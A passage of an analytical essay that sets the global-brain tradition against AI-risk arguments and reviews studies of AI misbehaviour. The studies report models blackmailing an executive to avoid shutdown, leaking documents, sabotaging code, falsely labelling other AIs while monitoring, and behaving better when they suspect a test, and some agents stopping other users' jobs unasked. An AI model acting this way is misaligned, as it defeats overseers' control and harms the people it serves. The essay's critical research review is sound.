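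The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely, or that engineers could easily install the one they wanted. It is also compatible with objective moral truths, since a machine might plan very well and be unable to grasp them, or grasp them and not be motivated by them. Bostrom allows that people might build a superintelligence that values human welfare. The convergence thesis has exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, and an agent that arrives late among equally powerful rivals may find that they have already taken all the resources.

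Together, the theses show only that a disaster is possible. To predict one, we need to add that people will probably build a powerful agent with the wrong goal, and that nobody will be able to stop it. The theses do undermine the hope that wisdom brings goodness, which Teilhard held all his life and Yudkowsky held in 1998. They also undermine trust in a machine that behaves well because it needs us. A machine that cooperates only to get more paperclips made will stop when cooperating no longer helps it make them.

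### A brain with no body

In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, Heylighen (2012) replied to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had given a careful version of the argument for an intelligence explosion. Heylighen objected that intelligence depends on a rich, constant exchange with the world through senses and movement. A program that improved itself in isolation would be like a brain in a vat, with nothing to learn from. He concluded that superhuman intelligence could emerge only as a distributed, self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies.

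If Heylighen is right, the goals of a lone machine matter much less, because it will never become superhuman. But language models have since learned a great deal without bodies, because billions of people had already touched, measured and tested things and written down the results. Part of Heylighen's argument survives, since the knowledge did come from contact with the world, but this doesn't show that people have to remain part of the system. An AI that runs laboratory equipment or controls robots can make its own measurements and tests.

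### Goals that develop

In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), Weinbaum and Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels attacked the concept of intelligence that arguments like Bostrom's rely on. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments. Weinbaum and Veitas objected that this definition takes for granted the agent, its environment, the boundary between them and the goal. A newborn baby has very little of this ready-made and picks up most of its aims as it grows. Working out which problems to solve also takes intelligence, and it has to come before solving them.

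They call this earlier process open-ended intelligence. Many different agents interact, at first without any order, and gradually coordinate until groups of them form new individuals. Values develop the same way. In a large market, sellers may at first ask very different prices for the same thing, but as buyers and sellers exchange information, the prices converge on one that nobody chose.

Weinbaum and Veitas also sketch a way to measure this kind of intelligence. It combines integration, or how closely the agents' behaviour is connected, with operational complexity, or how many different things the whole group can do. They define integration as

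I(P) = ΣH(pᵢ) − H(P),

where H(pᵢ) is the uncertainty about what one agent will do, in bits, and H(P) is the uncertainty about the whole group. Suppose two agents each go left or right at random. If they choose independently, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about each and 2 about the pair, so integration is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If they always match, there is only 1 bit about the pair, and integration is 1.

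Weinbaum and Veitas want the most intelligent groups to fall between these extremes. That is sensible, because a committee is useless if its members ignore each other or all repeat the chairman. But the sketch contradicts itself. In the main text, independent agents have the highest operational complexity, but under the formula in the appendix they have none, because it adds up the information that different parts of the group share and independent agents share nothing.

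Even if they are right about where goals come from, a goal that develops by itself can still be bad. In one of their own examples, a healthy cell mutates into a cancerous one that is just as stable. They also say that values resist change once settled, which is close to Bostrom's claim that agents will protect their goals. And they admit that open-ended intelligence seems "inherently unpredictable as to its final products", which may be true but gives little reason to expect its goals to be safe.

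Weinbaum answered Bostrom more directly in a message that Goertzel quotes. He called the orthogonality thesis deeply flawed, arguing that competence and goals "co-evolve and co-determine each other". This describes animals and children well, but it doesn't show that engineers can't build a mind differently. Weinbaum thought they might, and agreed that reducing intelligent agents to followers of rigid goals would be very dangerous. He blamed that danger on a narrow approach to intelligence, not on the technology itself.

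### What Goertzel concedes

Goertzel jokes often in his 2015 review of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but he accepts most of their argument. He summarizes it in six claims and says how much he agrees with each.

| Claim | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence is very likely possible | Tends to agree |
| Machines that improve themselves are a very likely route to it | Tends to agree |
| People will usually find its course very hard to predict | Tends to agree |
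| A human-level AI that starts with friendly goals and can rewrite itself freely will probably abandon them in the end | Tends to agree |
| Its later goals will most likely have little in common with human values | Partly agrees |
| The human race will quite likely end as a result | Mostly disagrees |

The fourth is a large concession because Goertzel doesn't expect the goals programmers give an AI at the start to last. His optimism therefore depends on what replaces them.

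Goertzel objects mainly to the words "in principle" in the orthogonality thesis. Physics allows many things in principle that are too unlikely to worry about, and he wants to know which goals very intelligent minds will have in practice. As in his 2010 post on the "Scary Idea", he says that the minds people build won't be random picks from all possible minds, because people will design and teach them. He suggests that an AI could absorb complex human values by interacting with people, without anyone writing the values down.

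This was a good forecast of how developers would come to train AI systems. But goals that aren't random can still be dangerous, even if developers train the system with care.

Goertzel fairly objects that the "wide range" of goals in Bostrom's instrumental convergence argument could mean 90 per cent of possible minds or 0.01 per cent, and nobody knows which. He also argues that machines obsessed with preserving themselves and their goals would lose to machines willing to create successors quite unlike themselves. He may be right, but this seems worse for people, because if the winning machines drop every goal that holds them back, concern for humans could be one of the first they drop.

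He thought a superintelligent mind was very unlikely to pursue a goal as stupid as making paperclips. But the goal is stupid only in that people see no value in it, and the dispute is about whether a brilliant planner would have to share our values.

Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for an AI that cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. Goertzel made the more useful suggestion of studying when this happens by experimenting on AI systems less intelligent than people. Researchers have since begun to run experiments of roughly this kind.

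### Heylighen's reply of 2026

The tradition's fullest answer is *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, August 2026). Heylighen agrees with Yudkowsky that human values are too complex to write down. Even a shopper with a list of 24 criteria couldn't say whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or one and a half times. So Heylighen expects a machine that maximised a fixed formula to repeat the mistake of King Midas, who lost his food and his family by wishing for gold. But unlike Yudkowsky, he thinks such a machine could never be clever enough to threaten everybody. His argument has four steps.

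1. Values come from organisms that must maintain themselves.
2. Language models have no drive to maintain themselves.
3. They absorb human values along with human text.
4. A machine that purely maximised one goal would face a search too large to compute.

The first step of the argument explains how animals came to want things. A living body falls apart unless it keeps taking in food and repairing itself. Natural selection removed the creatures that chose badly and left the others with likes and dislikes that substitute for selection. An animal that dislikes bitter berries, for example, spits them out before the poison can kill it. This account is convincing, but it describes only one way of acquiring a goal. A thermostat steers a room towards 20 degrees because somebody set the dial, even though it doesn't have to keep itself alive. Heylighen accepts that AI systems can pursue goals that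 users give them, and even form subgoals along the way. So the lack of a metabolism doesn't show that a machine is harmless.

Heylighen's second step is true in the sense he intends. If the electricity fails, a language model stops and does nothing to get the power back. He argues that the urge to dominate comes from competing for scarce resources, whereas people select AI systems for usefulness, which makes the systems more likely to flatter us than to fight us. This is a good answer to films in which robots wake up and want to rule, but not to Bostrom, whose argument doesn't depend on a drive to survive. Bostrom compares an instrumental goal to filling in a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to do it, but people with all sorts of aims do it because not doing it would get in their way. An agent that has to deliver a report on Friday has a similar reason to stop anyone from shutting it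 down on Thursday.

The third step is the most persuasive. A language model learns to continue human writing, so when someone asks it to complete "Killing innocent people is", it will very probably add something like "morally wrong". Developers then train it further on people's judgements of its answers. Heylighen concludes that it learns what is acceptable along with what is true, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to it. This helps explain why a chatbot usually understands what a person means by a request, which Wiener didn't expect of learning machines.

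The training texts include crime novels, court reports and the memoirs of dictators, which contradicts Heylighen's claim that they are highly unlikely to contain plans for murder or theft. They also record how much people fear death and enjoy power. If a model can learn kindness from text, it can learn these things too. The third step therefore weakens the second, because a machine that didn't evolve a survival drive could still learn to act as though it had one.

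People who download a model's weights can also retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and it keeps most of its skills. Although the model first learned its abilities and values together, retraining can change its values separately, as the orthogonality thesis allows.

The fourth step depends on there being too many possibilities for any computer to examine. In chess there are about 30 possible moves at each turn, and Heylighen assumes 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. An answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could take any of 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. Heylighen infers that a machine that judged everything by its effect on paperclip production would be overwhelmed by the possibilities. It could never even list the obstacles to its plans, which would include hurricanes, termites, sunspots and nesting birds.

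The arithmetic is right, but chess programs beat every grandmaster without looking at 10⁸⁸ games. They look a limited distance ahead, drop the lines that seem bad and estimate how good the remaining positions are. So the numbers rule out a perfect planner, but to be dangerous, a planner only has to plan better than the people trying to stop it. The same argument would also rule out a machine finding a cure for cancer, because that search involves an equally hopeless number of possibilities.

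Heylighen acknowledges shortcuts but replies that they need values, since something has to tell the planner what is relevant. But those values only need to serve the goal. A burglar notices open windows and sleeping dogs without sharing the householder's morals. He also doesn't need a complete list of things that could go wrong, only a good idea of the likely ones.

Heylighen's argument about flexibility is better. He thinks people cope with a changing world because their many values check one another, and that a machine with a single overriding goal would be less creative and so less intelligent. If that is true, companies have good commercial reasons not to build a paperclip maximiser. But a system with a mixture of values could still do serious harm if it pursued one task too persistently.

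Heylighen makes one exception, for AI agents that could copy themselves. If the copies varied, selection would favour those that spread best, whether or not they were useful. Such agents might evolve aims of their own and compete with people for electricity. This is close to Hendrycks's view, except that Hendrycks expects ordinary competition to lead to this outcome, while Heylighen treats it as a special case to avoid.

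### What language models have done in tests

In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 leading models from several developers. In the best-known experiment, researchers gave a model control of the email at a fictional company. The model read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The rate was 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. In other versions, some models leaked confidential documents when the company's plans conflicted with the goal they had been pursuing, even though nobody threatened to replace them.

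So a system can resist being shut down without having evolved to survive. The blackmail also counts against Heylighen's claim that a model will not produce unethical continuations, because public writing strongly condemns blackmail. Elsewhere in his paper, he recognises the danger when he imagines an AI that blackmails its user's boss to save the user's job, but he expects training to prevent this.

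The experiment was very artificial, though. The researchers deliberately left the model few other options and put the affair where it would find it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's team as saying the point was to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people". Some models may have been playing the part that the story seemed to call for. That would fit Heylighen's picture of them as predictors of text, but the executive would still have been blackmailed. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test.

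Training has since removed this particular behaviour from Claude. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 2025 study and Anthropic's response to it. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a post about the same work, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. Anthropic settled on training examples in which the user, not the AI, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or escaping oversight. These examples were quite unlike the test, but training on them still improved Claude's behaviour in it. This is good evidence for Heylighen's view that developers can correct a model's values, and he cites the work. It is weaker evidence about situations that nobody has thought to test, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere, as Claude Opus 4's blackmail rates of 55 and 6.5 per cent suggest.

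*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes new failures in which models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, gave false labels when assigned to monitor other AI, and coached whistleblowers. Anthropic notes that the models came from several developers. These case studies show that such failures can happen, but not how often. A model that coaches a whistleblower may be acting on values it learned from people and that its operator never asked for, so absorbing human values could make a system less obedient as well as kinder.

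Unlike the paperclip maximiser, these systems have mixed and inconsistent values, as Heylighen says. But they sometimes pursue a task, or try to keep themselves running, in ways that nobody approved. He thought their lack of a drive would prevent this.

### Do the returns run out?

A machine with bad goals is much less dangerous if it can't become much more capable than people, and Heylighen thinks there are limits to how capable it can become. Extra computing power helps a great deal with well-defined problems such as chess, coding and proving theorems, but much less with societies, markets and the weather, where the information needed for a good prediction may not exist. Models recently improved so much by taking in knowledge that people had already gathered, which they can do only once. A machine also can't learn much about the world by rewriting its own code. Heylighen therefore expects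 diminishing returns from self-improvement and cites early results in which AI agents did significantly worse than people on open-ended research even with plenty of computing power.

He mentions AI's impressive recent results in proving and disproving mathematical conjectures. These results fit his exception for well-defined problems, but they also show that models trained on human writing can go beyond what people have written.

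His exception also matters more than he acknowledges. Improving AI consists largely of mathematics, coding and experiments run on computers, so much of it is the kind of work he says extra computing helps with. A machine could therefore be very good at designing its successor even if it were hopeless at predicting markets.

As long as people do a large share of the research, they limit its pace, however fast the machines are. This fits Heylighen's picture of people and machines making up for each other's weaknesses, but the limit would disappear if machines could do the people's share too.

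Even if Heylighen is right that each improvement will be harder than the last, progress can still speed up. The arithmetic in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay allows for this. Diminishing returns prevent an intelligence explosion only if the difficulty grows fast enough, and Heylighen doesn't estimate how fast it grows.

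## Groups of AI systems as a source of danger and of hope

Bostrom and Heylighen argued mainly about what one machine might become. Developers now often run groups of AI agents, which are models that can use tools, send messages and carry out a task in many steps. According to *Worse Together*, by Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), OpenAI used a large number of agents working together to get its recent result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. AI safety researchers are therefore asking again what a group can do that none of its members can, a question the global brain theorists started with. Most of them do not share those theorists' expectation that the answer will be good for people.

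### Many systems in place of one

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler argued that superintelligence would probably arrive as many separate AI services rather than as a single agent. He expected companies to build each service for a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a chip. Together the services could do whatever a superintelligent agent could, including speeding up AI research, but no service would need long-term aims of its own or a reason to stop people from switching it off. His forecast of many systems has held up better than his forecast of limited jobs, because customers also wanted agents that would work for hours with little supervision.

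In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and their colleagues at Google DeepMind take up Drexler's idea and consider what happens if nobody plans the combination. Their example is a financial report. One agent takes the order and asks a second to find market news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, a fourth runs code to look for trends, and the first writes the report. None of the four could have produced it alone. A network that could do this for enough kinds of work would have general intelligence even if no agent in it did. Tomašev and his colleagues call such a network a "patchwork AGI". They expect one to develop because the best model is too expensive for most jobs and a cheap specialist will do.

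People might not notice when it arrived, because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems no member can solve alone. People might also belong to the network, but as subcontractors to agents that set the objectives and hand out narrow expert questions or physical errands. Heylighen trusted the global brain because people were parts of it, but being part of this network would not give people any say in what it does.

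As a safeguard, Tomašev and colleagues propose making agents trade in a controlled market. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner and put down a deposit, which it would lose if it did harm. An agent that filled a shared database with near-copies of existing entries would pay a fee. If activity suddenly surged, automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading, as they do on stock exchanges in a crash. Tomašev and colleagues think a group may even be easier to govern than one very capable agent, because overseers can see what agents send each other but can't easily see how a single model reasons.

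That is a good point as long as agents have to use the market. But agents are worth money only if they can affect the world outside the market, and every channel to the outside is also a way around the rules. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a powerful company, or the patchwork itself, might take control of whoever runs the market.

### Harm that no system intends

AI systems that each obey their owners can still cause a disaster together. In a 2021 essay, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch imagined companies automating their management one after another. Each company's AI does what its owners ask. Automated companies prefer to deal with each other because people are slow, and those that deal fastest grow fastest. In time they use up resources people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water, although no AI set out to. Critch called this kind of process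 "agent-agnostic" because it hardly matters which agents take part. If one company pulls out, a rival fills its orders. Alexander's Moloch and Bostrom's outsourcers work in much the same way, but Critch's version is more awkward for AI developers because aligning every system with its owner wouldn't stop it.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in groups of AI agents by the agents' goals and by what we want from them.

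| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Two self-driving cars at a junction each wait for the other |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Two farms' agents pump a shared well dry |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where we want them to compete | Pricing programs learn to keep prices high without exchanging a message |

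Each farm's agent may be perfectly aligned with its owner, but both owners want the same water. That is why Hammond and colleagues think aligning each agent isn't enough. The things they list that make failures more likely include networks in which one agent's small error spreads to the rest, and "emergent agency", where a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation reports that several of these predicted threats have now occurred. It concludes that a group can be unsafe even if each of its members is safe. One of its examples is GTG-1002, a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers gave Claude one harmless-looking piece of an intrusion at a time.

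In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), the philosopher Susan Schneider states a similar worry in the language of the older tradition.

1. AI becomes "hyperintelligent", which means either superintelligent or, like a savant, far better than people at some things and poor at others.
2. At least one such system becomes a global brain, with a worldwide presence on the internet and parts that adapt to one another.
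3. People exchange information with it in both directions, through phones, wearable computers or brain implants.
4. These people therefore become part of a global brain.

She thinks chatbots already satisfy the premise about hyperintelligence, and that social media users satisfy the one about exchange, since a feed learns from them and changes what they believe. She isn't sure whether a global brain exists yet, but expects one within five to ten years if current trends continue. This conclusion is less dramatic than it sounds, because if scrolling through a feed can make someone part of a brain, we can infer little from membership about how the brain will treat them.

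Who controls the system matters more. Schneider distinguishes a "leashed in" global brain, which some organisation controls, from an autonomous one that develops its own aims. The autonomous kind could arise from what she calls the AI megasystem control problem. Google, Microsoft and their rivals each try to make their own products safe, but the products interact, and no company or government has authority over the result. She says that watching one chatbot to predict the whole system is like watching one bird to explain a flock. The system's boundaries may also be hard to define, because a single app can belong to several networks at once.

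Schneider's evidence that dangerous aims would emerge is thin. It includes an OpenAI experiment in which teams of simple agents learned to hoard objects during hide-and-seek, but hoarding helped them win the game OpenAI was training them to play. The control problem is still real. Tomašev and colleagues think a network is governable if somebody can set rules for all of it, and Schneider points out that nobody currently can.

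### When institutions no longer need people

Heylighen's hopes depended on people staying indispensable. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) agree that being indispensable has protected people so far, but argue that AI could end that protection without any sudden takeover.

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they will.
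2. They do so partly because people vote, buy, strike and protest, and partly because they need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces the work and thought, both protections weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to the others, as when companies use their money to change the law.
6. People could end up unable to influence what happens, or even to feed themselves.

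The argument depends most on the claim that institutions serve people because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and for more than a century about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers. So people buy most of what the economy makes, largely with money they earn by working. If AI does the work, that money goes elsewhere, and companies have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes from AI companies instead of income tax also needs its citizens less, much like a ruler with oil money.

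All this could happen while people get richer. Suppose the economy grows tenfold and the share that goes to people falls from 60 to 12 per cent. People would have twice as much as before, but the economy would mostly serve somebody else. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

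Economic need isn't the only thing that protects people, though. Pensioners in rich countries do little paid work, yet governments treat them fairly well, because they vote and because younger people have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil. So decent institutions can last for decades without the need that may have helped to create them. These examples are less reassuring for a country where nearly everyone does little paid work and the companies that pay the taxes also fund election campaigns.

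*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects that scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The objection is fair, but the argument assumes only that AI will eventually do most work better or more cheaply than people, and a pause would just postpone that. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

### One agent against nine

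Developers mostly train and test models' behaviour one model at a time. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) examined whether good behaviour survives in a team. They gave the same job either to a single agent or to a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager split the job into eight parts, and the programmers could not message each other.

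One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and meeting the budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people to catch enough cases. Even without a single false alarm, that would cost 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 a patient.

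When a team wrote the program, the share of cases it caught was 59 percentage points lower with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The most capable model didn't have the largest gap in every task. When the task was to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator can't predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone.

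In the sepsis task, agents in teams mostly kept to their own parts. Teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for differences in testing, discovery and repair, the gap was 4 points, so by this statistical estimate these behaviours account for about 84 per cent of the original gap. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

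Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and adding agents may not cure it. Suppose an agent working alone checks the whole program on 90 per cent of jobs. In a group of ten, each agent expects the others to check, so it checks on only 15 per cent of jobs, independently of the rest. The chance that nobody checks a given job is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 per cent, so the chance that somebody does is about 80 per cent. The group is less safe than the single agent even though it makes more checks on average, 1.5 per job against 0.9. Copies of one model probably aren't independent, and if they all skipped the check on the same jobs, the chance that somebody checks would fall to 15 per cent.

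Having agents chat as a group or review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change anybody's code, and to have the manager write down in advance what a safe system must do. In most cases this brought teams back to roughly the single agent's level. A similar remedy worked on consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted to evade sanctions or manipulate voters. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents with an independent ethics lead scored better on ethics than a single agent did.

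Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choices as the standard, which is questionable because a hospital that runs out of money also loses patients. But the way the work was divided led the teams to value lives less, without anyone telling them to.

### An agent for each person

Those teams shared a goal, but Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen studied agents that each served a different user. The users had to share a scarce resource in each of 77 scenarios, tested with up to five models from three companies. The researchers compared these separate agents with a single coordinator that served every user. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5.

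| What the users shared | Measure of success | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of code added, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar, with facts arriving over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

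In another set of tasks, agents arranged group meals and trips in which one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The reasons varied. In the computing task, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share that ever acted fell from 82 to 25 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and from 66 to 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Some models' agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, and the group usually scored higher when they did. In the meal and trip tasks, other agents nearly always sent the special request in time, but the agent placing the order had seen it in only about half to two-thirds of cases.

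Agents sometimes did worse when they could message each other. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that couldn't message each other succeeded 81 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for those that could. The agents without messaging still had shared patient notes, so they could coordinate by leaving traces for one another, as Heylighen's termites and Wikipedia editors do. This method, called stigmergy, works for AI agents too, but it needs a well-kept record. In the computing task, which had no such notes, teams that couldn't message reached only 7 per cent of the best possible value.

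These results favour a coordinator, but it had the advantage of seeing every request. Rival companies would not willingly show all their plans to one agent. A central controller is not always necessary either. In the clinic, the researchers gave every agent three plain instructions, such as booking the patient before ending the call. The teams' success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, well above the coordinator's 84.3. Somebody still had to write the instructions, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems that arise by themselves may have neither a leader nor shared rules.

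### Collective intelligence as protection

If bad organisation can make good agents do harm, better organisation might help people avoid it. Yang and Sandberg (2023) make this case for humanity as a whole in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*. Sandberg worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, so this hope comes from within AI risk research. He and Yang compare humanity to a tightrope walker, who can't foresee every gust of wind but can carry a pole that helps with all of them. A society that combines its members' knowledge well would likewise cope better with threats such as pandemics, nuclear crises and dangerous AI, including threats nobody predicted.

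They have some evidence that groups can do this. In one contest, teams had to find ten weather balloons scattered across the United States. The winning team took less than nine hours, because it shared the reward with both the finders and the people who recruited them. In laboratory studies, groups that do well at one kind of task tend to do well at others, and a single factor explains 43 per cent of the differences in performance. How members interact, such as whether they take equal turns in conversation, matters more than how clever each member is.

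Yang and Sandberg say such intelligence rarely emerges spontaneously just because people are connected. They say it needs members who think differently, have roughly equal influence and don't all copy each other. Online networks, where a few accounts can reach almost everybody, tend to work against it. Their hope is more cautious than the one Heylighen and Bollen had for the Web in 1996.

They are less convincing about conflict. They suggest that a group can be stronger when its members want different things, as in a school of fish, where each fish senses a little of the water and prefers its own direction. But the fish all want to eat and avoid being eaten. Combining different information is much easier than reconciling different interests, as the fight over the computing budget showed. A society that gets better at solving problems could also get better at making weapons.

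Weyl's belief that corporations, democracies and religions are already superintelligent rests on a similar view of groups. According to the Harvard Gazette, he compared them to Gaia, James Lovelock's idea that life and its environment form a self-regulating system. His warning about separating AI from people follows from this comparison, because AI alone would lack the feedback that keeps such a system stable. He pointed to Japanese factories, where workers improved their own steps once they had the right information about the whole process, and to Polis, a tool used in Taiwan that shows people what they have in common with opponents.

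By the usual definition, though, a corporation is superintelligent only at some things. It can build an airliner, which no person could build alone, but it can't play chess much better than its best player does. And if corporations and religions count as superintelligent, then some superintelligent groups have done a great deal of harm even though they were made up of people.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, extend the hope to AI agents. They call the idea of one machine bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of organising minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain, for example, didn't understand the economy his records kept going. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from eight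 billion people working with a far larger number of agents.

Evans and colleagues draw their main evidence from single models. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers found that this reasoning resembles an argument between several points of view. Strengthening the argument made the answers more accurate, and training that rewarded only accuracy made such arguments more common. This is good evidence that debate helps reasoning. But one company trains and owns the model that produces every side of the debate, so the finding fits a single powerful machine as well as it fits a group of systems.

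Their proposal for safety is better. They want institutions with fixed roles, like a court that can function whoever the judge is, because correcting agents one by one won't work for billions of them. An AI system at a labour department might check a company's hiring software, while another in the courts checked the government's. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues likewise argue that agents sharing finite resources need designed institutions as well as good training.

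The sepsis experiment supports them in part, since the role of safety lead helped a great deal. But the programmers also had clear roles, and by keeping to those roles they missed dying patients. An institution of this kind needs someone responsible for the whole result. Evans and colleagues add that "humans remain in the loop", but they don't explain why competing firms would keep humans there, which is the problem Kulveit and colleagues raise.

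### Who cites the older tradition

Schneider openly builds on the global brain hypothesis, citing Wells and 1990s work by Heylighen and Goertzel, though not Teilhard or Vernadsky. She says the older hypothesis "tends to be utopian" because its supporters didn't anticipate alignment problems, cyberattacks and social media bubbles. That is a little unfair to Hibbard, who warned the first global brain workshop about selfish machines in 2001, and to Heylighen, who was writing about computer viruses by 2007.

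Most of the others came to the subject through different sources. Yang and Sandberg, Srinivasan and colleagues, and Paliskara and colleagues cite no noosphere or global brain source. The report of Weyl's talk mentions Lovelock but nobody from the tradition. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Anthony Giddens and the AI researcher Stuart Russell in support of their six claims. Hammond and colleagues introduce their risks with work by Critch, Drexler and economists who study pricing algorithms. Evans and colleagues cite Vinge, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry, and even the organicist Spencer, but not Teilhard, Turchin or Heylighen.

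Tomašev and colleagues don't cite Teilhard or Heylighen either, but their long reference list includes the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and a 2019 paper on decentralised AI that Goertzel co-wrote.

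## What becomes of the person inside a larger mind?

A network of people and machines could solve problems very well, avoid every disaster described so far, and still leave its members with little life of their own. Teilhard saw this danger in the crowds that states and factories had assembled in his lifetime. In *The Phenomenon of Man* he complained that all this organising had produced "the ant-hill instead of brotherhood". But he still believed in joining people together. He called modern totalitarianism a distortion of something magnificent, and thought people should react like engineers whose machine has run wild, who check their calculations and keep the power source. He suspected that the organisers had gone wrong by leaving out the person.

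### Union and the person

Teilhard held that "union differentiates", meaning that when things truly unite, whether they are cells, citizens or souls, they become more distinct instead of blending.

1. Being separate is different from being a person. A hermit is very separate, but someone becomes a particular friend, teacher or parent only through other people.
2. Love can join people without blurring them, because it is love for someone in particular.
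3. Nobody can love a crowd or an abstraction in this way, so a united humanity needs a centre that is itself personal.

That centre is the Omega Point, which Teilhard called the "ultimate centre of personality and consciousness" in a 1942 essay quoted in *The Cosmo-Mystic*. Unlike the claims about friendship and love, the claim about the centre isn't plausible without religion, so a global brain theorist who drops the theology needs another reason why the whole would care who its members are.

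The cells in a body only half support the principle. Union has made them differ, since the body has hundreds of kinds of cell, but it hasn't made each cell an individual. A red blood cell, for example, ejects its nucleus as it matures, which leaves more room for carrying oxygen. It can no longer divide, it wears out in about four months, and it is almost identical to trillions of others. This doesn't matter to the cell, which feels nothing, but a person whom society treated this way would lose a great deal.

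An oboist in an orchestra comes much closer to what Teilhard wanted. She plays a line that nobody else plays, it makes full sense only with the other parts, and she hears the result. She can also go home, criticize the conductor and look for another orchestra. The violinists have less room to be distinct, because a whole section plays the same notes and bows in the same direction. So even in a good union, how distinct people become depends on their part.

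Under total surveillance, a citizen is connected to the state more closely than an oboist is to her orchestra. The police know what he reads and whom he phones, and their file on him matches no one else. But people who know they are being watched tend to say what everyone else says, so he becomes less of an individual even as he becomes easier to identify.

Teilhard could reply that surveillance isn't true union because there is no love in it. That is reasonable, but if only unions that enrich their members count as true, the principle can never fail, and we can't use it to predict which kind of union we will get. It works better as a test of an existing union. Teilhard's own picture of the finished noosphere might not pass. He wrote that each member would see, feel, desire and suffer for itself "the same things as all the others at the same time". The members would stay separate, but it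 is hard to see how they would differ from one another.

### The charge of totalitarianism

Critics of the idea that society is an organism fear that if people are only its cells, a ruler can justify doing anything to them. Heylighen attributes this objection to defenders of free markets, who connect the idea with Mao, Hitler and Stalin. He answered it in March 2000 in Principia Cybernetica's *The superorganism*, and at more length in his 2007 paper. He claims that closer integration will increase freedom and diversity.

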